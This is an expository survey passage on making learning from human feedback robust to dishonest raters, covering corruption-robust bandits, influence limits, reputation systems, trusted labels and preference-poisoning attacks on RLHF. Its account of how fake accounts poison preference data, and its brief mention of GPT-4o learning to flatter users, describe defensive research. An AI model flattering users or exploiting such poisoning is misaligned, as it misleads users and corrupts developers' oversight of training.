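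The learner needs to choose at random to get this advantage. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, prove that when people's preferences stay fixed, the best achievable regret is of order d√T + √d·C′ against a weak adversary and d√T + dC against a strong one. With 100 features, each unit of corruption adds regret of order 10 against the weak adversary and 100 against the strong one. But a learner that chooses by a fixed rule can't do better than order d√T + dC′, even against a weak adversary, because an adversary who knows the rule can predict each choice. Earlier algorithms specified how many times to try each option, which allowed the options to be tried in a fixed order, whereas Liu and colleagues' algorithm draws every choice at random.

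However, random choices can help a strong adversary if preferences change over time. The usual method for learning rewards that change divides each observed reward by the probability of choosing that option, to make up for the rounds in which the learner didn't choose it. If the learner chooses an option with 1% probability, that option's observed reward is multiplied by 100. Di and Gu (2026) explain in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* that a strong adversary can wait until the learner chooses such an option, and each unit of its budget then does 100 times the damage. A weak adversary gains nothing from this, since its lie about that option takes effect in only 1% of rounds.

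Di and Gu replace this division with an estimate that is less sensitive to rare choices, and achieve regret of order d√T + dC even when preferences change arbitrarily from round to round. Changing preferences therefore do not increase the order of regret against a strong adversary. The learner must know C, and for general sets of options the method takes far too long to run when there are many features.

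Human feedback falls between the two models. Raters have to see both answers before voting, so a dishonest rater always knows what the learner chose, as a strong adversary does. But a strong adversary can also falsify any answer it likes, which an attacker with 1% of the accounts can't do if the learner sends each question to a random rater. In the example with option 2, that attacker would supply only about 180 of the 17,800 rewards, and option 2 would still look best. The theory for strong adversaries may therefore overstate the danger, unless the attacker can easily create more accounts or choose which questions to answer.

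### Performance in the worst cases

Regret measures total reward, so a learner can have low regret and still serve a few people very badly. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead judge a learner by its average reward in the worst share α of outcomes. In their setting, the learner carries out a task in each of T rounds, and a rater compares the result with a fixed reference. The adversary sees each vote and can reverse up to C of them. For a learner that knows how its environment responds to its actions, they prove that regret on this measure is at most of order

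(d/κ)√(T/α) + dC/(κα)

If the developer cares about the worst fraction α of outcomes, the term for honest data grows by a factor of 1/√α and the term for false votes by a factor of 1/α. For the worst 1% of outcomes, these factors are 10 and 100.

The difference arises because an average over the worst 1% gives those outcomes 100 times as much weight and ignores the rest. In a million rounds, only about 10,000 outcomes fall in the worst 1%. With a hundredth as many relevant votes, the random error is ten times larger. An adversary can put all its false votes among those 10,000, where their share is 100 times larger than it would be among the full million.

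The tolerance that leaves the order of regret unchanged therefore falls from √T to √(αT).

| Share of outcomes that counts (α) | Growth of the honest-data term | Growth of the false-vote term | Tolerance that leaves the order unchanged, for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 5 | 450 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 100 |

With ten features, a tolerance of 1,000 has little effect if the developer cares about average performance. If the developer cares about the worst 1%, the same tolerance makes the second term 1,000,000, leaving out κ and constants. This is one unit per round, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. However, these are upper bounds, and a better method might lose less.

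Ni and Lai tested their algorithm, which gives uncertain votes less weight, as Di and colleagues' does, in a small simulated task with 6,000 rounds, 20 false votes and α = 20%. Its total regret was about 2,600 to 2,700 under four kinds of attack. A method that allowed for the same number of false votes but weighted all votes equally had about twice as much regret, 5,400 to 5,500.

A third method, which made no allowance for false votes, sometimes had lower regret than the protected ones even under attack, because it explored less. But its margin of error became unreliable. With 80 false votes, the true reward weights fell outside that margin at some point in all ten trials, while they stayed within the margins of both protected methods.

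## Limiting the influence of unknown raters

Sending each question to a random rater offers less protection if an attacker can supply more of the votes by opening extra accounts, known as fake identities or sybils. People have also bought influence. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a side market where anyone could pay to have an article rated highly on the news site Digg.

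Online services usually look for suspicious accounts, using cues such as the wording of a review or the age of the account. Christiano points out in the dissertation that nothing prevents an attacker from building accounts that look authentic. An alternative is to give every unknown rater very little influence and let it grow as the rater proves useful. The drawback is that the system at first ignores most of what honest newcomers know.

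### The Influence Limiter

Resnick and Sami's Influence Limiter is a method for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what a user will like. The system predicts, for one user at a time, the probability that the user will like an item. Other people's ratings of the item arrive one by one, and each can change the prediction. Later the user tries the item and rates it, which reveals whether they liked it.

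Every rater has an allowance, which starts at c/m. Here m is the number of fake identities the system must withstand, and c is the total damage the designer will accept from all of them together. Each new rating goes through these steps:

1. Calculate how far the rating would move the prediction if the system took it at face value.
2. Calculate how much this move would increase the error if the rater turned out to be wrong.
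3. If that is more than the rater's allowance, shrink the move until it fits.
4. Once the user has rated the item, add any reduction in error that the move caused to the rater's allowance, or subtract any increase.

Raters can never risk more than their allowance, so it can't fall below zero. This means an account can do at most c/m more harm than good over its whole life, and m accounts together can do at most c. An attacker gains nothing by having one account spoil a prediction and another repair it, because the first loses what the second gains. Resnick and Sami call a system (m, c)-robust if an attacker with at most m fake identities can't cause more than c of immediate damage, summed over all items. Under mild technical assumptions about the attack, the guarantee holds whatever share of the raters is honest.

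Suppose error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the user likes the item and 0 if not. Let c be 1, the damage done by turning a perfect prediction into a completely wrong one, and let m be 100, so a newcomer's allowance is 0.01. If the prediction is 50% and the newcomer is certain the user will like the item, the system moves the prediction only to 51%. If the newcomer is right, the allowance rises to about 0.02. It roughly doubles with each of the next few correct ratings, because a small move from 50% gains about as much when right as it loses when wrong. After eight correct ratings, the rater can move a prediction from 50% to 100%.

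The table covers an honest rater who is always right, when every prediction starts at 50%. The last column gives the total extra error across all items, compared with a system that trusted this rater from the start.

| Fake identities allowed for (m) | Starting allowance | Correct ratings before full influence | Total extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 8 | 1.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 15 | 2.79 |
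| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 21 | 4.45 |

Each hundredfold increase in m adds about 1.66 to the extra error, so the extra error grows with the logarithm of m. Resnick and Sami prove in general that the information the Influence Limiter discards from each honest rater is at most of order log(m/c).

This loss occurs only once per rater and is small for someone who rates a thousand items, but many people rate only a few. When m is 10,000, five correct ratings from a newcomer reduce the error by 0.003 in total, whereas they would reduce it by 1.25 if the newcomer were trusted.

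### Why honest newcomers have to wait

Resnick and Sami also prove that any (m, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(m/c) from each genuine rater. This lower bound is within a constant factor of the upper bound.

The proof uses attackers who guess at random. For example, an attacker might open 1,024 accounts that each guess on different items. After five ratings, about 32 of them have a perfect record by luck. If the system then gave them full influence, each would move the system's next prediction from 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. On average this raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.5, so the 32 accounts together would add 8 units of damage in one round. After eight ratings, only about four accounts still have a perfect record, and they would add 1 unit. To keep the total damage to about 1 unit, the system therefore has to wait for roughly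 eight ratings before giving an account full influence, and for one more each time the number of fake accounts doubles.

During that wait, a genuine rater who is always right has the same record as the lucky guessers, so the system has to treat them all alike. Less accurate raters take longer to stand out. Someone who is right 60% of the time needs about 190 ratings before their typical record beats those of all but one guesser in 256, the share who guess right eight times in a row. Each of those ratings carries only about a 34th as much information as one from a rater who is always right, so the total information discarded is similar, which is why the theorem is stated in terms of information rather than ratings.

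If the attacker can create unlimited accounts, some account will match any record by lucky guessing, however long and accurate the record is. A system that is safe against every such attack must therefore discard everything that genuine raters tell it. To be useful, a protected system needs something that limits m, such as a charge for opening an account. The limit can be rough, because the logarithm keeps the effect of overestimating m small.

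The guarantee also allows some attacks, because it limits net damage across all items but not damage to any particular one. An attacker can gain influence by rating a hundred ordinary films honestly, then use it to promote one product. Resnick and Sami chose this design because a fixed limit on each item would never let good raters gain influence. They also note that anyone who only wants to maximize their influence should rate honestly.

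A more serious gap is that the system penalizes raters only for the immediate change a rating makes to a prediction. A false rating can also distort later predictions of other items, because the system uses stored ratings to identify raters with similar tastes. Resnick and Sami compare this to a trader who misleads other traders and then profits from their mistakes. Misleading traders this way is difficult in a market, but recommender systems typically apply a well-known algorithm to the ratings, so an attacker can easily calculate a false rating's later effects.

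### Asking the user to rate more items

The ratings of the user receiving the recommendations can also limit the influence of false data. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) study what they call linear algorithms, whose predictions are weighted mixtures of what they would predict from honest data alone and from false data alone. The data aren't labeled as honest or false. But each time the user rates a product, the part of the mixture that predicted the rating better gains weight, and over time this is the part based on honest data.

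For a user who has rated k products, when a share ε of the data is false, they prove that

average distortion ≤ (1/k) × ln(1/(1 − ε))

The distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the false data. In a system that predicts likes and dislikes, accuracy falls by at most the square root of half the distortion. If 10% of the ratings are false, a system that would otherwise be right 80% of the time can stay above 75% by asking each new user to rate 21 products first. The same formula gives about 140 products if half the ratings are false, and about 920 if 99% are.

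Yan and Van Roy added false ratings to a public set of Netflix film ratings. The false ratings distorted a nearest-neighbour algorithm, the type many commercial systems used at the time, far more than the bound allows for linear algorithms. A linear algorithm and a closely related one both stayed below the bound. All three were reasonably accurate, so the protection did not seem to make predictions much worse. But it does require users to rate dozens of products before they get any recommendations.

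### Honest users who don't know one another

Both methods need repeated feedback that the system can compare with one user's own ratings, but in a large marketplace two people may deal with each other only once. In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2014) asks how well honest people can do in such a marketplace if they can't tell who else is honest.

In each round, two of the N users meet and decide whether to interact. If both agree, each receives a payoff, which may be negative. One example is a community where people do each other favours. The giver of a favour receives a payoff of −1, and the receiver's payoff averages slightly more than 1 but is often 0. If someone reports getting nothing from a favour, nobody else can tell whether they were unlucky, the giver never did it, or they are lying.

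Regret compares the honest users' total payoff with what they would have earned if they had all known one another from the start and interacted only with each other.

The protocol keeps a table with the probability that each pair of users should interact. Every probability starts at 1, so at first everyone interacts with everyone. After each round, a learning algorithm slightly raises or lowers the probabilities, depending on which changes would have improved past payoffs. If honest users were doing much worse than the benchmark, bringing them together and separating them from everyone else would be a clear improvement, and the algorithm would already have moved in that direction.

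Christiano proves that total regret is at most of order N·s^(2/3) when each user has s interactions with payoffs between −1 and 1. Each dishonest user therefore adds regret of order s^(2/3), which is about 100 at s = 1,000, ignoring constants. In the published version, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016), Christiano emphasises that the number of interactions each person needs does not depend on community size. The protocol works even if most users are malicious.

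Christiano also shows that no protocol can reduce this loss below order s^(1/2), or about 32 at s = 1,000. In the proof, every payoff is a coin flip between +1 and −1, so any protocol earns zero on average. But over 1,000 flips, a typical user's total ends up about 32 above or below zero. In hindsight, one could pick out a group whose dealings with each other happened to go well, but no protocol could have found that group in advance. Since the guarantee has to cover every possible group, it must allow for a loss of this order.

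Honest users also add regret of order s^(2/3) each, because the protocol has to learn about them too. If a share h of users is honest, the average regret per honest user is of order s^(2/3)/h. The table shows how many interactions each user needs before this average falls to 0.1 per interaction, again ignoring constants. The last column assumes that the upper bound can be improved to order s^(1/2), which Christiano thinks is likely.

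| Honest share (h) | Interactions needed under the current bound | Interactions needed if the bound improves |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,400 | 120 |
| 50% | 8,000 | 400 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The guarantee applies to every group at once, including groups of people who simply share unusual tastes. This partly answers the objection that robust methods silence sincere minorities. If a tenth of users dislike what everyone else likes, they will eventually do nearly as well as if they had dealt only with each other. But as the last row shows, this may take a very long time for a small group.

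The protocol is weaker than the Influence Limiter against fake identities. The Influence Limiter's designer sets a limit c on total damage in advance, but in this protocol each fake account can cause more damage the longer it stays. With a thousand fake accounts and s = 1,000, the bound allows total damage of about 100,000. Christiano acknowledges that the bounds are not tight enough to deter attackers from creating accounts in bulk, and suggests that new users could pay a deposit before each interaction with an established user and get it back if all goes well.

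The protocol also assumes that each report arrives before the next interaction begins. If 10,000 interactions take place at once, its regret is at least of order 10,000.

### Feedback and social networks

Christiano's dissertation applies the same idea to feedback that shapes what a system does. In each round the system makes a decision for one user, who then reports how bad the result was. The system chooses among a fixed set of policies, and the benchmark for honest users is the best single policy in hindsight.

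If each user receives s decisions and a share ε of users is manipulative, the extra regret per user is roughly √(sε). With 100 decisions per user and 10% manipulators, this is about 3.2, or 0.03 per decision. The extra regret depends on how many manipulators there are, not how much data they submit, so an account that sends a million false reports still counts as one manipulator.

When there are no manipulators the formula gives zero, and Christiano writes that the algorithms are then as statistically efficient as traditional ones. But a designer gets this result only by choosing the right learning rate, η, which sets how strongly each report changes the system's behaviour. One of the dissertation's theorems bounds the total regret by an amount of order

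ηT + (D + ln K)/η

where T is the total number of decisions, D is the number of manipulators and K is the number of policies. The best η depends on D, which the designer doesn't know. For 10,000 users with 100 decisions each and 1,000 policies, the bound comes to:

| Learning rate chosen for | Regret bound if nobody manipulates | Regret bound if 1,000 users manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulators | 5,300 | 386,000 |
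| 1,000 manipulators | 32,000 | 63,000 |

Preparing for 1,000 manipulators therefore raises the bound about sixfold when everyone is honest. A designer faces much the same choice when setting a tolerance for false votes without knowing how many there will be.

Links between users can reduce the loss in learning efficiency. An attacker can create thousands of accounts and connect them to each other, but has to persuade real people to connect with them. Christiano's method treats users linked in a social network as more likely to be alike. The extra regret then depends on the share of honest users' links that lead to manipulators, instead of the share of manipulators among all users. Suppose half of all accounts are fake, but only 1% of honest users' links lead to them. With one decision per user, the extra regret falls from about 0.7 to 0.1, so the guarantee is already useful the first time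 someone uses the system.

That figure assumes that people have very many links. The full bound adds (ln k)/k to the 1%, where k is the number of links per user. With 100 links per user, this term is about 4.6%, and the regret is 0.24 instead of 0.1. Christiano suspects that the logarithm is unnecessary but shows that a term of order 1/k must remain. If the network consists of separate clusters of k people and only one person in each cluster ever uses the system, the links provide no information about the people who do.

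Sharing feedback between users helps much less when there are many options and each user reports only on the one they received. Christiano proves that if a system has 100 options and makes 50 decisions for each user, any learner can fail badly for some large group of users, even though a single option would have suited all of them perfectly. A learner that can't assume people have the same tastes, or that they are honest, has to test most of the options on each person separately. The problem is much smaller when the system chooses among many policies but each decision has only a few possible outcomes.

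### When nobody reveals the right answer

The Influence Limiter works because the user eventually rates the item. In RLHF, there is often no later evidence of whether a label was true. Without that evidence, the system can't increase any account's allowance. To keep the total damage below c, it would have to limit each account to c/m of possible harm over its lifetime. The information it discards would then keep growing with every honest label, instead of levelling off at order log(m/c).

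A developer could instead score raters by how often they agree with each other, but then whoever controls the most accounts decides which answers count as correct. If fake accounts cast 60 of the 100 votes on a question, lying raises their influence and lowers that of the honest raters. Even without an attack, raters would lose influence whenever they sincerely disagreed with the majority. Scoring raters against the reward model has a similar weakness, because the model learned from the same votes. Checking some labels against trusted ones avoids this problem, but someone has to supply the trusted labels.

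The damage a false label does is also hard to measure, because its effect spreads to similar answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that false preferences affect the learned policy less directly and less predictably than false numerical rewards do, which makes attacks harder to plan. For the same reason, a developer would find it hard to charge each rater for the harm they caused. A developer who trains on all the labels at once doesn't even have predictions from before and after each label to compare. Retraining the model without each rater's labels in turn would show their effect, but would be very expensive with thousands of raters.

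A limit on the number of labels per account can be set without knowing the right answers. It could hinder attacks like the one by Hilel and colleagues, in which a single user changed a model's behaviour for everyone. But an attacker with many accounts could get around it, and could also choose which answers to compare. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies attackers who add their own comparisons to the training data to make the system learn a policy they have chosen.

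The method in Christiano's dissertation fits some chatbots better because it does not need an independent source of truth. Each user reports how well the system served them, and the guarantee is about the honest users' own reports. This suits a chatbot whose users vote on the answers to their own questions, as long as they come back often enough or have informative social links. Hired raters judge answers intended for other people, so the guarantee would protect the honest raters' own satisfaction, while the developer wants to know what is good for the public.

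Even with users' own votes, sharing feedback helps least when a system has a huge number of possible answers and gets feedback only on the one it gave, as is usually the case for a chatbot. The developer could reduce this problem by letting the system choose between a few complete versions of the chatbot. But if honest users vote for flattery, as they did with GPT-4o, a flattering version would satisfy the guarantee, because the guarantee defines success by what honest users report.

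## How trusted labels and known authorship reduce the cost

The error floor for votes applies when they are anonymous and the learner can't trust any of them. Developers often have more information, such as which labels came from the same rater, or a few labels from someone they trust. This can lower the floor a lot, but only under assumptions that an attacker can try to break.

### Grouping labels by rater

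In the earlier example, 73% of honest votes favour A and 10% of raters are false. If each rater votes once, no method can guarantee an error below 5.6 percentage points. Now suppose each rater compares 100 pairs of the same kind, such as a short answer against a long one. An honest rater picks A about 73 times, give or take 4. A rater who picks B every time is easy to spot, so false raters have to vote much as honest ones do to avoid detection.

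The developer can use this by calculating each rater's share of votes for A and taking the median of those shares. If all the false raters fall below the honest ones, the median lands at the 44th percentile of the honest raters, which is 0.14 standard deviations, or about 0.6 points, below the true centre. No method can guarantee a much smaller error, and the table shows the same for other numbers of votes.

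| Votes per rater | Typical spread of honest raters' shares | Error that no method can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 points | 5.6 points |
| 25 | 8.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 4.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 400 | 2.2 points | 0.3 points |

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, proved the general result. Each rater supplies k labels, a share ε of raters is false, and each honest rater's answers follow a distribution within total variation distance η of the one the developer wants to learn. With enough raters, their method reaches an error of order

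η + ε/√k

and no method can achieve a better order even with unlimited raters. Their proof covers any number of options but requires ε to be below 1/900, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of options. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) took up the problem of finding faster methods.

The result depends on honest raters answering alike. The η term accounts for differences among them, and it doesn't shrink as k grows. If honest raters' leanings vary around 73% with a standard deviation of 10 points, false raters can hide among the people who sincerely like B. With 10% false raters, the floor is then about 1.5 points at 100 votes per rater, and more votes can't bring it below 1.4.

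These differences also mean that a developer who concentrates labels on fewer raters to catch liars learns more slowly if there are no liars. With 10,000 votes from 10,000 honest people, the standard error of A's share is 0.44 percentage points. If 100 honest people cast 100 votes each and their leanings vary as above, it is 1.1 points, because the result depends on which 100 people the developer hired. Reducing it to 0.44 points would take six times as many votes.

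### Learning a whole model from many raters

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, extended the idea from a single share to almost any model that a developer might train. There are N raters with k labels each, and fewer than half are false. The extra error, compared with the best model of the chosen type, is at most of order

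1/√((1 − ε)Nk) + ε/√k

ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 raters, 100 labels each and 10% false raters, this is 0.0033 + 0.01, or about 0.013. Doubling the number of raters reduces it only to 0.012, but doubling the labels from each rater reduces it to 0.009. An honest rater's 100 labels alone would give an error of order 0.1, so honest people gain from pooling their data even when some of the others are malicious.

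If everyone is honest, the second term disappears and the error has the same order as that of an unprotected learner. The method doesn't need to know ε, so the developer avoids the choice of tolerance that makes a robust bandit learner slow. It works as follows:

1. For each pair of raters, find the model whose error rates on their two sets of labels differ most. That difference is the distance between the raters.
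2. Keep every rater who is close to at least half of the others.
3. Train on all the labels from the raters who remain.

Since more than half of the raters are honest, anyone who passes step 2 must be close to at least one honest rater, so they can't do much harm. Konstantinov and colleagues don't account for computing time. For a large reward model, the search in step 1 would be impractical.

They also prove that this requires knowing who wrote each label. A learner that pools the labels without tracking authorship can end up with an error above ε/(8(1 − ε)), which is 1.4% when ε is 10%, however much data it has. Even a learner that uses authorship can't always reduce its error faster than ε/k, however many raters it recruits. For models in general, it is unknown whether the true limit is closer to ε/k or ε/√k.

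Knowing who gave each label helps least on rare questions. Suppose 100 raters each label 100 comparisons, only one of which involves an answer that recommends seeing a doctor. If ten of the raters are malicious, they can label the other 99 honestly and vote against the recommendation on that one. Their labels look normal overall, but the share of raters who prefer the recommendation falls from 70% to 63%, the same drop as with anonymous votes. The unavoidable error shrinks only if each rater labels more comparisons on the same issue. Fake identities are a separate problem, because an attacker with enough of them can control more than half of the raters.

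### When most raters are dishonest

When most of the data is dishonest, a learner with no other information can't tell which data to believe. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, showed that if a share h of the data is honest, the learner can still produce a short list of about 1/h candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning. A developer can then use a small set of verified data to pick from the list, a setting that Charikar and colleagues call the semi-verified model.

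The list can be short because false data add a candidate only if they form a separate cluster roughly as large as the honest group. With 20% honest data, there is room for only about five clusters of that size. False data that resemble the honest data can't move the estimate far.

The number of verified labels needed to choose from the list of candidates grows with the logarithm of its length. Suppose the right candidate correctly predicts 80% of verified labels and each wrong one predicts 50%. About 130 labels are enough to pick the right candidate out of five with 99% confidence, and about 200 to pick it out of a hundred. Even at $10 each, 130 labels cost only $1,300.

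The developer could also ignore the untrusted data and learn from the verified data alone, which is better when there are few quantities to learn. Suppose each reading covers 10,000 quantities, each with a standard deviation of 1, and 20% of the untrusted readings are honest. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the best candidate from the untrusted data is about 2.2 from the truth in straight-line distance. The average of 20 verified readings is about 22 away, and matching the candidate takes 2,000 verified readings. With only 100 quantities, 20 would match it.

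More untrusted data doesn't remove the error of 2.2, and Charikar and colleagues prove that some error of this kind is unavoidable. Their guarantee is much weaker for comparisons. For the logistic loss, which a developer minimises when fitting the Bradley–Terry model, they call their bound "essentially vacuous". The bound on the extra loss is of order 1/√h, which is at least 1, while a model that predicts 50% for every comparison has a loss of only 0.69.

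The verified labels also determine whose preferences the system learns. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) uses the same approach to recover the tastes of one group, such as students, from a market survey that doesn't record who is a student. The developer hires a few students to rate a random selection of products, and the method finds survey answers that fit their ratings. A sincere minority's preferences can therefore be learned or left out, depending on who supplies the verified labels.

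In their model, everyone surveyed gives r yes-or-no ratings, and members of the target group make errors at rate p. The group can be as small as 1/(2 − 2p)^r of the sample. With ten ratings each, that is one person in 1,024 if members make no errors, and about one in 110 if they get one rating in five wrong. If the group is any smaller, everyone else can answer in a way that makes the data look completely random. But for 100 products, the method needs on the order of a million people with three ratings each, and 10²⁰ people with ten ratings each.

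### Using disagreement to find the liars

When questions have a single right answer, a few trusted answers can be enough. Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, assume that a share h of raters is always right and the others may answer anything. If h is 40%, a wrong answer can get at most 60% of the votes, so when more than 60% of raters agree, they are right and the learner doesn't need to ask the trusted party. When the larger side has 60% or less, the learner asks the trusted party and drops everyone who was wrong. That removes at least 40% of the pool, so the raters who are always right now make up at least two thirds of it.

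If 20% of raters are honest, the first such check against a trusted answer raises their share to at least 25%, the second to at least 33%, and the third to at least 50%. The fourth removes everyone else. Awasthi and colleagues prove that 2/h trusted answers are always enough, where h is the share of raters who are honest, however large the dataset. The number of ordinary labels per example also stays constant as the dataset grows.

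Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, call this a "win-win" argument. False raters expose themselves if they lie together, so they can avoid exposure only by answering correctly. Zeng and Shen extend the method to honest raters who sometimes make mistakes, and to comparisons between two items. But the honest raters' error rate must be below h/16, which is 2.5% when 40% of raters are honest and 6.25% when all of them are. In the small study where people repeated their own comparisons, roughly one answer in five went against the rater's own leaning, so this guarantee doesn't cover ordinary preference labels.

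The argument also assumes that each rater gives the same answer to the same question before and after a check. But an attacker can earn trust first and lie later, as with the Influence Limiter. The usual response is to keep mixing in hidden questions with known answers. If 20 of a rater's 1,000 questions are hidden checks and the rater lies on 10% of all questions, there is a 12% chance that the checks miss every lie. If the rater lies on only 1% of questions, that chance rises to 82%.

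Honest mistakes make lying harder to detect. A rater who is wrong 20% of the time fails about 4 of the 20 checks, and one who also lies on a tenth of questions fails about 5.6. To catch 90% of such liars while wrongly accusing only 5% of honest raters, the developer needs about 240 checks per rater. That is nearly a quarter of the 1,000 labels, and the developer learns nothing new from them about what people want.

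A developer can learn more from the same number of trusted answers by choosing where to use them. *Sorting from Crowdsourced Comparisons using Expert Verifications* (2023) assumes that ordinary comparisons are correct when two candidates differ clearly in quality and arbitrary when they are nearly equal. Experts then judge the nearly equal pairs. This saves expert time when errors come from honest confusion, but an attacker who lies about clear cases breaks the assumption.

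### Judging quality with a mostly unreliable crowd

Many tasks have no answer key, such as choosing the best tenth of a large collection of essays. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a manager who wants to do this with n raters and n items. A share h of the raters is reliable and the others may collude. The manager wants the best share β of the items, and accepts an average quality that is lower by γ on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and, for the raters, logarithms, the following numbers of judgments are enough:

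- from each rater: 1/(βh³γ⁴)
- from the manager: log(1/(hβγ))/(βγ²)

Neither depends on n. The table shows the results when β is 10%.

| Reliable raters (h) | Accepted loss of quality (γ) | Judgments from each rater | Judgments from the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 50,000 | 1,200 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 800,000 | 5,300 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 780,000 | 1,400 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 12,500,000 | 6,200 |

The manager's workload is realistic, since someone with a million essays could read 1,200 of them. With only a thousand essays, the manager would do better to read them all. Steinhardt and colleagues show that the number the manager must read is close to the minimum, at least when h is no larger than β. The raters' workload is far more than one person can do, but Steinhardt and colleagues think their bound can probably be improved.

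Two raters will rarely have judged the same items, so to compare them the method fills in each rater's missing judgments, assuming that the complete table contains only a few distinct patterns of opinion. The reliable raters share one pattern, and at most 1/h patterns can be as common as theirs. The manager's own judgments then show which pattern to use. Without those judgments, a dishonest majority could copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly but with the items swapped around, and no one could tell from the data which version was real.

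The reliable raters don't have to match the manager's scores, and some can be harsher than others. But when the manager thinks one item is much better than another, the reliable raters must tend to agree, and their errors must be independent. The manager must also wait until all the raters have finished before judging any items. If colluding raters knew in advance which items the manager would judge, they could rate those accurately and promote their own choices among the rest.

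### Asking several raters the same question

Repeating each question is the simplest protection, since it needs neither trusted labels nor a record of each rater's past answers. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives a bound on how often a majority vote is wrong. If v raters vote independently and each is wrong with probability q, then

P(majority is wrong) ≤ 2e^(−v(1 − 2q)²/2)

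Suppose honest raters are right 80% of the time, false raters are always wrong, and the developer assigns raters at random from a large pool. The bound guarantees an error below 1% with the following numbers of votes:

| False raters in the pool | Chance that a vote is wrong (q) | Votes per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 30 |
| 10% | 28% | 55 |
| 20% | 36% | 136 |
| 30% | 44% | 736 |
| 37.5% | 50% | No number is enough |

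The bound overestimates the number of votes needed, and 13 would be enough with no false raters. But the general pattern holds. Below 37.5% false raters, repetition removes the manipulation but takes more votes as the share of false raters rises. Above that level, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. If the developer needs every label in a dataset to be right, the number of votes needed per question also grows with the size of the dataset. For 10,000 questions and no false raters, the bound requires 81 votes per question instead of 30.

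As with the nine-rater panel, the protection fails if colluding raters can choose their questions. Honest raters can also make the same mistake. Zeng and Shen mention a survey in which more than 60% of people wrongly believed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. A majority vote would give the wrong answer, and a larger panel would make that answer look more certain.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, measure the effect of shared errors on a system that learns while acting. In each of K rounds, M sources compare the system's behaviour with a fixed reference. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over all rounds. The best achievable regret is of order

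√(K/M) + ω

With 10,000 rounds, one source and no bias, the regret is about 100, and 25 sources reduce it to 20. If the total bias ω is 50, an average of half a percentage point per round, the regret is 70 with 25 sources and 60 with 100. Adding more sources can't bring it below 50, because they may all have the same bias. A learner that pools the labels and treats them as unbiased can have regret of order ω√K, which is 5,000 here.

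Majority voting has another drawback: it exaggerates the reward differences learned from preferences, even when everyone is honest. If 73% of people prefer A, a panel of nine picks A 93% of the time. A developer who records only the panel's verdict and fits the Bradley–Terry model gets a reward difference of 2.6 instead of 1, and larger panels exaggerate the difference more. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) similarly predicts that the probabilities a classifier learns from majority votes become less accurate as the number of labels per item grows. Keeping all nine votes as separate labels avoids this error, but then false votes affect the learned reward again.

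### Applying these ideas to preference data

A learner can use authorship only if the data records who gave each label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that rater IDs are not reliably available in RLHF data. It also notes that more labels bring the learner closer to the right answer only if each one is a noisy sample of the same stable preference. A rater whose standards drift during a long session breaks this assumption without intending to mislead.

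Where rater IDs exist, a developer can estimate each rater's reliability while training the model. *RE-PO* (2025) alternates between estimating how likely each label is to be correct, given the current model and the rater's record, and updating both the model and the records. Suppose the model gives A a 73% chance of being better than B, and a rater picks B. If the rater has been reliable 90% of the time, the label has a 77% chance of being correct. If the rater has been reliable only 60% of the time, that chance falls to 36%, and training then favours A. But this method still scores raters against a model trained on their own votes, so a coordinated group can make honest raters look unreliable.

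*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater a trust value that can be negative. The model multiplies the reward difference by this value before predicting the rater's choice. A rater who always prefers the worse option gets a negative value, so the learner benefits from reversing their labels. The raters don't have to judge the same pairs.

This creates an ambiguity, because reversing every reward and every trust value gives the same predictions. The method resolves it by starting with equal trust in everyone, so the larger group of raters determines the result. It found the correct rewards in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, but in none with one reliable rater and three adversaries. With ten raters, it succeeded about 99% of the time whenever reliable raters outnumbered adversaries.

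Here a few trusted labels would help a great deal, because there are only two candidates. If each trusted label is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of 13 would pick the correct candidate about 99% of the time. Trusted labels would help less against an adversary who lies selectively. In Hosseini and colleagues' tests, the method gave less weight to raters who lied only some of the time, instead of reversing their labels. An attacker could also lie consistently to get a negative trust value and then answer honestly, so that the learner would reverse correct labels until it adjusted.

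Some developers already use verified data to select from larger collections. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained one reward model only on labels that people had verified. That model then helped select comparisons from a much larger unverified pool, with no further human supervision. This method should make it easy to reject false labels on familiar kinds of answer. But the verified model can't reliably judge answers unlike those it has seen, and those are the answers where an attacker has the most influence.

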